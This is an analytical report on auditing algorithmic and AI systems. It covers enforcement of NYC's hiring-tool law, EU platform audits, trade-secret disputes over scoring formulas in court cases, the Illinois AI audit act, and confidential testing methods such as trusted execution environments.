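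In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

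Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Both write for DCI, which carries out these audits. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, consult the city's technical experts and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations.

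That reply is weak because few people will complain about a tool if they do not know an employer has used it. Enforcement may still improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who favours tougher enforcement.

Local Law 144 has given researchers information about hiring tools that they would not otherwise have had, but this information has not shown whether employers discriminate less. Wright and colleagues think this is impossible to determine from the published record because nobody knows which employers are missing from it.

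### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's platform audits cover more, including duties to explain how a service recommends content and not to use children's personal data to target advertising. The auditors also criticise their clients more often. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round report except Wikipedia's, published in 2024, contained negative conclusions. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms got a negative overall opinion, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat got a fully positive one.

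The figures from KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, look very different.

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Both accounts can be right, because auditors judge each duty separately and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed three of its 50 duties, or 6%, would get a negative overall opinion. Readers need the results for each duty to tell a platform with one fault from a platform with twenty.

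The improvement between rounds could mean that platforms complied better, that auditors became more lenient, or that the tests became easier. The DSA Observatory notes that some reports used benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. If a platform can decide what counts as a clear explanation of its recommendations, a positive audit opinion may be weak evidence that users understand the explanation. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audit reports on recommendations, advertising and the profiling of children, wrote that little was known about how well such audits ensure compliance.

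A negative audit opinion carries no automatic penalty, because the Commission has to decide whether to investigate and fine the platform. Albert uses X's change of auditor to question how seriously the Commission takes the audits. If the Commission does not act on critical reports, a platform loses little by replacing the auditor who wrote them.

### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to set standards for AI audits, which would differ from standards for AI systems. A standard for loan models might limit the difference in error rates between men and women, while an audit standard would specify how to measure that difference and what to report. In New York, an audit standard could have banned random scores and required auditors to show the effect of missing data.

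The board would be permanent because AI changes quickly. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year went from handling only text to handling images too. An audit designed for the first version would have missed many of the later one's risks. Published tests can also lose their value if developers train on them. The board could replace old tests and issue guidance on new systems without waiting for a legislature.

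The standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose would combine general principles with more specific rules. They worry that companies may do just enough to meet a fixed numerical limit. They want companies, auditors, regulators and the public to take part, including people whom AI has harmed. Those groups would decide the board's structure and funding, and whether it should approve auditors or only publish standards. The choice of funding matters because a board that depended on AI companies for money would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor who depends on them.

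Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit must be able to end in failure. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault and the company fixes it before release, the report should still describe the fault. Otherwise the company can use the auditor as an extra test team and publish a clean report. Readers would not learn that the company's own checks had failed, and other companies could not learn from the mistake. Manheim and colleagues would even treat it as a warning sign if a company had no record of catching safety failures before the auditor arrived.

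They are less clear about what should follow from an audit's findings. In one place they say that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers, just as an audit can find a company insolvent without the company having failed the audit. Elsewhere they say that standards groups should set tests that models must pass before development or release can continue. The first approach is easier to defend for a new board, since an elected legislature has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. Legislators could then specify in law which findings stop a release.

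### Whether it is too early to require audits

Companies often argue that governments should not require AI audits until there are reliable ways to do them. Some evidence supports this argument. New York required audits without settling how to do them, and some employers published meaningless results. For the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that only the lowest of their assurance levels was feasible. A company that passes a weak audit may also gain public trust it does not deserve.

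But delaying audit requirements would not necessarily produce better methods. Britain's 1844 law on company accounts, for instance, came long before modern auditing standards. New York's law gave researchers 116 audits to criticise, in which they could identify specific faults to correct. Auditors can also already do some of the work, such as checking whether a bank kept its records and counting how many men and women it approved.

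It is better to require those parts first and to make auditors state what they did not test. Legislators should be more careful about rewarding a company for passing an audit, for example by protecting it from lawsuits, because an unreliable audit could then leave injured people worse off than no audit.

### Certifying companies and registering auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one of the existing standards for checking how a company manages AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI. The company must assess risks, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An outside body can certify that it meets the standard.

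A certificate would be useful evidence that the loan model's vendor has a process for handling complaints. It would not show that the model is accurate or fair, because the certifier examines the management system and does not have to test every model. A vendor could follow its procedures carefully and still choose a poor measure of fairness.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and for how they conduct these audits, in addition to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to approve. This makes it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates, but a company seeking certification still chooses and pays its certifier.

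Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt more directly with the auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 takes up a similar idea of independent verification organisations.

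A register would help a bank find auditors and let the state track complaints, but enrolment alone would not prove that an auditor is competent. SB 813's original plan carried a greater risk because private certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the promise of legal protection would make a lenient certifier especially attractive.

American financial auditing offers a stronger model. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for their audits, inspects their work and can penalise them. A similar body for AI could have found the random scores in New York's audits by inspecting a sample.

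### When companies learn to look auditable

The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can change an organisation's priorities. People may begin to value the parts of their work that an auditor can measure and neglect the rest, and better auditors might not solve this problem.

If a regulator judges the bank by its impact ratio, the bank could improve the ratio by approving more people from the disadvantaged group for very small loans at high interest. Its records would be complete and its figures correct, but the applicants might be no better off. In New York, an employer can avoid an audit by giving its tool slightly less official weight in hiring decisions. This would change how the process is described, but candidates might notice no difference.

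Power's argument also applies to a standards board. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's safety culture, partly by surveying its employees. The survey could reveal problems missing from the official documents, but if it became part of a regular audit, managers could coach employees on their answers.

Auditors can make this harder by changing their tests and by looking at results that matter to the people affected. At the bank, they could compare the size and cost of loans as well as approval rates, and ask refused applicants what happened to them. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat encouraging, because the plants with more independent auditors reduced their actual pollution as well as the figures in their reports.

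## Trade secrets as a reason to withhold

If an auditor asks the loan model's vendor for its training data, the vendor may refuse, claiming that the data are a trade secret. Northpointe gave the same reason for withholding the COMPAS formula. Sometimes the claim is right and disclosure would give a competitor the benefit of years of work, but sometimes it is a convenient way to avoid scrutiny. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because companies do not register trade secrets and a judge decides whether something qualifies only if there is a dispute.

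### The legal tests

A 2016 EU directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions for information to be a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of information can qualify even if its parts do not, so a vendor's collection of loan records compiled entirely from public sources could be a trade secret.

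The main American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, sets a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Most states have their own laws with nearly the same test.

These laws target theft and broken confidences. A competitor may still discover the same information independently, or work it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully. The laws also do not give companies a general right to withhold information from a court or regulator. The EU directive preserves other rules that require companies to give information to public authorities, and the American act protects people who report a suspected crime to officials in confidence. A vendor may therefore have to show its data to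 a court or regulator even if the data are a trade secret.

### Which parts of a system qualify

| Part of the loan system | Fit with the tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong | A competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to train it |
| Source code | Strong for the vendor's own methods, weak for the rest | Much machine-learning code is already public |
| Training data | Strong for the records, weaker for a general description | The vendor paid to collect and clean the records, but a competitor gains little from knowing that they are past loans |
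| Cut-off | Moderate | It shows how much risk the bank accepts, but is of little use without the model |
| Test results | Mixed | Details of failed designs could save a competitor time, but a pass on a standard test reveals almost nothing |
| Error rates | Weak | Nobody can build a model from them, and outsiders can sometimes measure them |

The information near the bottom of the table is what the public most needs and is also the hardest to defend as a secret. ProPublica calculated COMPAS's error rates from public records, so Northpointe could hardly have claimed that nobody else could work them out.

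A vendor could reply that a bad error rate has commercial value as a secret, because banks would stop buying the model if they knew. The introduction to the EU directive gives this some support, suggesting that information has commercial value if taking it unlawfully would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. But the directive also protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the public interest, which would make little sense if companies could always keep embarrassing facts secret.

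### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding information starts with the claim that secrecy makes it valuable. A vendor can charge banks for its scoring model because they cannot get the same scores elsewhere for less. Disclosure would destroy that value, since a competitor could copy the model without paying for the research. Companies that expect this will have less reason to build good models.

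Suppose the vendor spent €2 million on the model and expects it to bring in €3 million. If the vendor had to publish the weights and a competitor's copy took half of that income, the vendor would receive €1.5 million and lose €500,000 overall. A vendor that foresaw this would not have built the model.

AI companies may depend on secrecy more than other companies do. A patent requires an inventor to publish the invention, and copyright protects the text of a program but not the method behind it. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute AI companies' trade secret suits to the relative lack of other legal protection and to fierce competition for engineers. Because the companies are suing competitors and former employees, the suits are good evidence that they fear copying, but do not show that they would lose anything by showing their secrets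 to an auditor.

The argument also requires that disclosure harm the company more than it benefits everyone else, a claim its supporters often leave out. Weakening the incentive to build loan models would be harmful, but so is a loan model that wrongly refuses thousands of people.

### Where the argument fails

Publication can destroy a trade secret's value, because a company cannot take the information back once competitors have it. But a vendor can show its weights to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the weights remain a trade secret. The auditor could leak them, but the vendor already accepts that risk with its own engineers. Trade secrecy therefore gives the vendor little reason to refuse a confidential inspection, though it is a reason not to publish the weights.

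Companies also claim too much protection when a secret's value depends on keeping customers ignorant. Suppose the vendor published its error rates and lost €300,000 of business from banks that discovered the model's poor record with self-employed applicants. The vendor would still make €700,000. More importantly, it would have lost the business because its product was worse than the banks had thought. Vendors don't need protection from that kind of loss to have an incentive to build good models, and the incentive may be stronger without it.

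American lenders have had to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal since the 1970s, and companies have continued to build credit scoring models and keep the formulas secret. This strongly suggests that companies can stay in business when decisions must be explained, though it does not prove that they could do so under every disclosure requirement.

The trade secret argument is weakest when a government uses the system to decide about someone's rights. A customer refused by one bank can often apply to another, but a defendant cannot choose another court. Governments also have duties that most private companies do not, such as giving people a fair chance to contest a decision to imprison or dismiss them. Even if the claims about incentives are all true, they show only that the government may have to pay more for a system it can explain. It could also use a simpler system,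 or none.

### Security and gaming

Some information is worth hiding even though it is not a trade secret. A rule for detecting fraud may be common knowledge among banks and have no commercial value, but a thief who knew the exact threshold could avoid detection.

The security argument is that people who can read a program's code can search it for weaknesses and use them to break into the system. This argument doesn't depend on competitors or incentives, so it can apply to a public body that sells nothing. It also supports withholding different information. A company worried about copying would want to hide its best methods, while one worried about attacks would hide passwords, network details and unfixed faults, but neither worry is a reason to hide error rates.

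The gaming argument is that people will change their behaviour to get a better result from the system without deserving it. Its strength depends on what they would have to change. An applicant who learns that her repayments must be below 35% of her income may pay off a loan. She is then more likely to be able to repay a new one, so the bank has lost nothing. But if she learns that the model has no data on loans from relatives, she could borrow from her brother to clear her credit card, which would raise her score without reducing what she owes.

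Disclosing a fraud-detection rule can make it useless immediately. If a bank checks every transfer above €5,000, a thief who knows this will send €4,900. The bank has a good reason to hide the threshold, but not to hide that it checks transfers or how often it blocks honest customers.

Companies can exaggerate these dangers too. X withheld its ranking weights on security grounds but published them only months later, so the risk may have been smaller than X first suggested, unless the company had found a way to reduce it. When a company cites security as a reason to withhold information, an auditor should ask what an attacker could do with it and whether the company could fix the weakness instead of hiding it.

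### A sentence based on a secret formula

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

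Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking whether the scores were accurate. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores and dispute the scores themselves. The trial judge had also given other reasons for the sentence.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports must also warn judges that Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool treats minority defendants fairly. Loomis got his scores and a general account of how the tool works, but neither he nor the judges saw the formula. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the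 case in 2017.

The reasoning has a serious gap, because a defendant who confirms that the tool has his correct age and number of arrests still does not know whether it weights those facts sensibly. Warning the judge about this does not help much either, because a judge who knows that a score may be wrong still cannot tell whether this one is.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS, made by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its code and formulas secret, even from the district. The district didn't check the scores or hire anyone else to check them. Several teachers and their union sued.

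In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed them to go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The teachers had a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs, which they could have lost because of a mistake in the data or code that they had no meaningful way to find. Their expert saw far more of the code during the case than an ordinary teacher could, and still could not reproduce the scores.

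The judge reasoned that if a public body bases such important decisions on a secret formula that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone, so he did not order SAS to reveal anything. The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

This solution respects both interests better than the one in Loomis. SAS could keep its secret, and the district could still use secret scores for purposes that did not threaten anyone's job. But the settlement did not help teachers check whether their past scores were right, and the expert's failure suggests that reading some of the code would not have been enough to tell them.

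### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the information she received showed that she had very good credit.

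Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score it had given a woman, but the company argued that a trade secret allowed it to say no more. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, and the dispute moved to another court. That court's expert recommended giving the woman the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the company's answer.

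In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU data protection law gives people a real right to an explanation of decisions like this one. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it sent her differed from the one the phone company had used.

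The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That could work well for the loan applicant whose income the bank had entered wrongly. If the bank told her that she would have got the loan with an income of €36,000 instead of €3,000, she would see the mistake without needing the formula. But such an explanation would not help her find out whether the model treats women worse than men.

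A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also barred an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would expose a business secret, because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. The Court left the court in Vienna to decide what the woman should receive.

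The right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. Having a loan officer confirm each refusal therefore might not exempt the bank from having to explain its decisions, especially if the officer almost always agreed with the score.

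### The code behind an electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on electricity. When someone applies, the supplier enters the applicant's details into government software called BOSCO, which checks official records and shows a green or red flag. The supplier has to follow the result, and an applicant who gets a red flag does not learn the specific reasons.

In 2018 Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public bodies, asked for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a set of test cases. Two lower courts agreed that the state could withhold the code. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the second court accepted a government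 report warning that people who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and reach tax records.

The state had written BOSCO itself, so it cited its own copyright and public security, rather than a vendor's trade secret, as reasons to withhold the code. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to release it to Civio. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts that both interests are legitimate, but holds that officials must weigh them against the public's interest in seeing the information.

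The judges thought the argument about incentives was much weaker here than for a private company. Copyright lets creators recover what they spent and encourages them to create more, whereas the state had built BOSCO because the law required it to, not to compete in a market. The court added that conditions could reduce the risk of misuse, such as forbidding Civio to share the code or requiring it to keep the code confidential.

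Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The court replied that if a danger common to all programs justified withholding code, nobody could ever get a public program's code. Disclosure could also improve security, because officials would take more care and outsiders could report weaknesses. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which also raised privacy concerns.

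The state said its description of the program was enough, but a description cannot prove that the program follows it. Civio argued that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent the law did not require. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that only the code would let people check exactly whether the program applied the law. The court gave this need for checking extra weight because no independent authority supervised such programs, so the case for giving code to a private group might be weaker in a country that had one. Civio has put many of the case files, including the description and the test cases, online through its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

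BOSCO is unusually well suited to this kind of disclosure because it is meant to apply rules that are already public, so someone can compare the code with them line by line. People would learn less from the loan vendor's code, since most of what matters is in the weights and the training data.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires companies to tell the public about the data used to train generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, if people in California can use it. Companies must post a "high-level summary" that covers at least twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026, quoting the court). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the company bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, and when the company collected them.

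xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that xAI based its case on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, taking its property without compensation and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

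On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He found that the company had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that the ruling meant only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

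xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported California on behalf of that group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief. Its summary, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large technology companies control what people can learn about AI and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

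xAI asked the appeals court again on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

xAI's trade secret argument is stronger for its datasets than for a summary of them. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from her drawings. A summary might tell her where a dataset came from and when xAI collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If she cannot use the summary to find one drawing, a competitor probably cannot use it to rebuild the dataset.

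A short summary could still reveal something useful, such as an unusual source that competitors had not considered. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for information it obtained from other people. This is a fair moral complaint, but it does not settle the legal question, because a new combination of other people's information can be a trade secret. CAIDP's report that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply is more damaging to xAI, because both companies compete with it and presumably have valuable data of their own.

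Both sides can draw on Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data. The US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without compensation, but that a company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing that the regulator could disclose them. California can argue that AI companies have known about AB 2013 since the governor signed it in September 2024. xAI can answer that the law also covers systems released as early as 2022, so it applies to data that companies gathered before they had any warning.

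### Where the courts drew the line

| Case | What the court wanted people to be able to check | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The facts that went into the score | The formula, even from the judge |
| Houston | Whether the score was correct | The formula, if the district stopped using it to dismiss teachers |
| Dun & Bradstreet | How the company used the person's data | Whatever the authority or court decides to withhold from her |
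| BOSCO | Whether the program followed the law | None of the code from Civio, which might have to keep it confidential |

Neither the Wisconsin court nor the Houston court made the vendor disclose its trade secret, but they disagreed about who should bear the consequences. Loomis had to accept a score he could not fully check, while Houston's school district risked losing the use of its scores. One explanation is that the COMPAS score was only one of several things the judge considered, whereas a low EVAAS score could be enough to end a teacher's career. That difference offers limited reassurance, since nobody can measure how much a score influenced a judge who also gave other reasons.

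The European rulings allow for degrees of disclosure. A refused customer may need only a clear explanation, while a court may need the formula to check that the explanation is true. Civio needed the code to check the program for everyone who applied. How much someone should see therefore depends on what they are trying to check and whether anyone else can check it for them.

The decisions differ in legal force. A trial judge's ruling in Houston does not bind other courts, and the Wisconsin ruling applies only in that state. The EU ruling binds courts in every member country and applies to private companies as well as governments. California's law requires companies to inform the public even if nobody has complained about a decision.

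### What each side can still argue

A private company's case for secrecy is strongest when it refuses to publish its weights, its original training records or an unusual method, but offers to let a qualified outsider examine them in confidence. Publishing them could permanently cost the company most of what it invested. The outsider could check nearly everything the public could, and probably more, since most people would not know what to do with the weights. The same reasoning applies to a fraud-detection threshold that would stop working once thieves knew it.

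Those who want disclosure can reply that the public would then depend on an inspector who might never look, or might miss the fault. Civio had no official role when it reported errors in BOSCO. The case for disclosure is strongest when a government makes the decision. If it wants to imprison someone, dismiss them or refuse them a benefit, that person should get enough information to find and challenge a mistake. This holds however much disclosure harms the vendor's business, because a vendor that cannot accept those terms does not have to sell to the government.

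## Ways to audit a system without publishing its secrets

A company has a better reason to keep its secrets from the public than from an auditor. It can give an auditor access while controlling who reads which material, or it can use special hardware or cryptography to run a test on a model without showing the model to the auditor.

### Who sees what

Tiered disclosure means giving different groups different amounts of information about the same system. For the loan model, it might work like this:

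| Reader | What they see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Weights, training data, test results and the bank's log, in confidence | That the companies have shown everything relevant |
| Regulator | The full audit report, and the evidence behind it on request | That the auditor looked hard enough |
| Refused applicant | Her own data, the reasons for the refusal and what would have changed it | That the bank treats other people the same way |
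| Public | The model's purpose, its error rates and a redacted report, with the secret parts blacked out | That the redactions hide only real secrets |

The public depends on the regulator to notice a careless auditor, so it matters whether the regulator gets the full report. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders a summary or a redacted version, and the full text to the company's board, its executives and, "in some cases", regulators. Illinois has had to decide whether its own officials should get the full text.

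### The Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of AI developers. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, so the loan model's vendor would be far too small. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also hire an auditor every year to check that they follow the Act's rules on these frameworks.

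The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to keep the material confidential, to read it on the developer's premises, and not to copy it or take notes.

The auditor then writes a report that describes any important departures from the rules and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

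The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years. People harmed by a model see only what the public sees, and the Act gives them no right to sue.

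### What the state cannot read

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials can ask for access, but under the Act they get the report "with redactions". Yet the Act also exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have them sometimes.

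Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model without finishing a test for biological weapons risk. The state's copy of the report might show only that the developer did not complete one required step, with the step's name and the reason for skipping it blacked out. The attorney general could not tell whether the developer had missed a signature or a safety test. Yet only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalty, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, depends on how serious the violation was. The attorney general could probably demand the full text during a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before reading it.

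The developer also judges its own redactions. The Act does not require the auditor to approve them or anyone else to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. Lying about a redaction might break the Act's ban on misleading statements, but someone would have to discover the lie before the ban could be enforced.

Illinois gains little by keeping its own officials from the full report. Each extra copy is another one hackers could steal, but officials could avoid the need for one by reading the report at the developer's office, under the same rules as the auditor. The exemption from public records requests already deals with the risk that a journalist or competitor could force the state to release the report. EU data protection law handles disputed secrets better, because under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling an authority or court sees the information and decides how much to pass on.

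### Independence and redaction in other states

The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one after a critical report. The Act does not specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

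Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. This is sensible preparation, but the Act's publication rules would not yet apply, so a developer could fix an embarrassing fault without disclosing it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows redactions on much the same grounds. It also makes developers describe and justify what they remove and keep the original for five years. The main difference is that California does not require an audit. An auditor in Illinois will be able to read the redacted text in a developer's safety framework, but California's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it. Californians who suspect that a company has redacted something embarrassing rather than secret have little to go on except the company's own description.

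### Federal testing with undisclosed rules

The federal government's approach is more secretive. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order says it doesn't require licensing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about the framework.

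Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its test questions, developers could train on them, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. But the government could still publish which risks it tests for, who does the testing and what happens when a model fails. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the test a model passed was demanding or whether officials treated companies alike.

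Illinois publishes the rules but keeps parts of the findings secret, which is better than the reverse. A federal rule can replace the state's only if, among other conditions, it requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Voluntary government testing alone would not be enough.

### On-site review and confidentiality agreements

In an on-site review, the auditor works in the company's office on the company's computers and takes no material away. The vendor of the loan model might let two named auditors search the training data on an office computer with no internet connection. A confidentiality agreement would define what they can discuss outside.

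According to Brundage and colleagues, companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then need a way to check the AI's work.

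Tight restrictions can weaken the audit. Suppose the auditor reports that the vendor deleted 15,000 loans from its data, and the vendor denies it two months later. An auditor who could not copy anything or take notes would have no evidence. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the full report and any text they redact, but it does not expressly require them to keep everything else the auditor read. The vendor could store a sealed copy of that material while the auditor takes away only its hash. If a dispute arises, the auditor can use the hash to check that the vendor has produced the same files.

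The agreement can also limit what the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts under which outsiders assess AI companies are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. This supports Manheim and colleagues' proposal to make the agreements public. Otherwise, if a report doesn't discuss training data, readers might take that as a good sign when the agreement had prohibited the auditor from discussing it.

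If the agreement would reveal where a company keeps its weights or how it guards them, the company could redact those details and still publish the clauses on who can delay the report, who can change it and which subjects are off limits. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, but it does not require anyone to publish the agreement.

### Testing a hidden model on secure hardware

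Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are meant to be hidden even from the computer's owner. A vendor and an auditor who do not want to show each other their data could use one to test the loan model:

1. They agree on a short test program that both can read. It takes a model and a set of applications and gives only the approval rate for each group.
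2. The processor loads the program into the protected area, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The vendor and the auditor check that the hash matches the program they agreed on. The vendor then sends the weights and the auditor sends the applications, both encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
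4. The program runs the test and signs the result, together with hashes of the model and the applications.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights. The vendor never sees the test applications, so it cannot recognise them and prepare special answers. The program has to be chosen carefully, because if it revealed every score, an auditor could submit enough applications to build a rough copy of the model.

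This method is fast. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which image-recognition models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long to run with this protection as without it. Some of that delay came from the small protected memory of older Intel chips, which is much less of a limit on newer ones.

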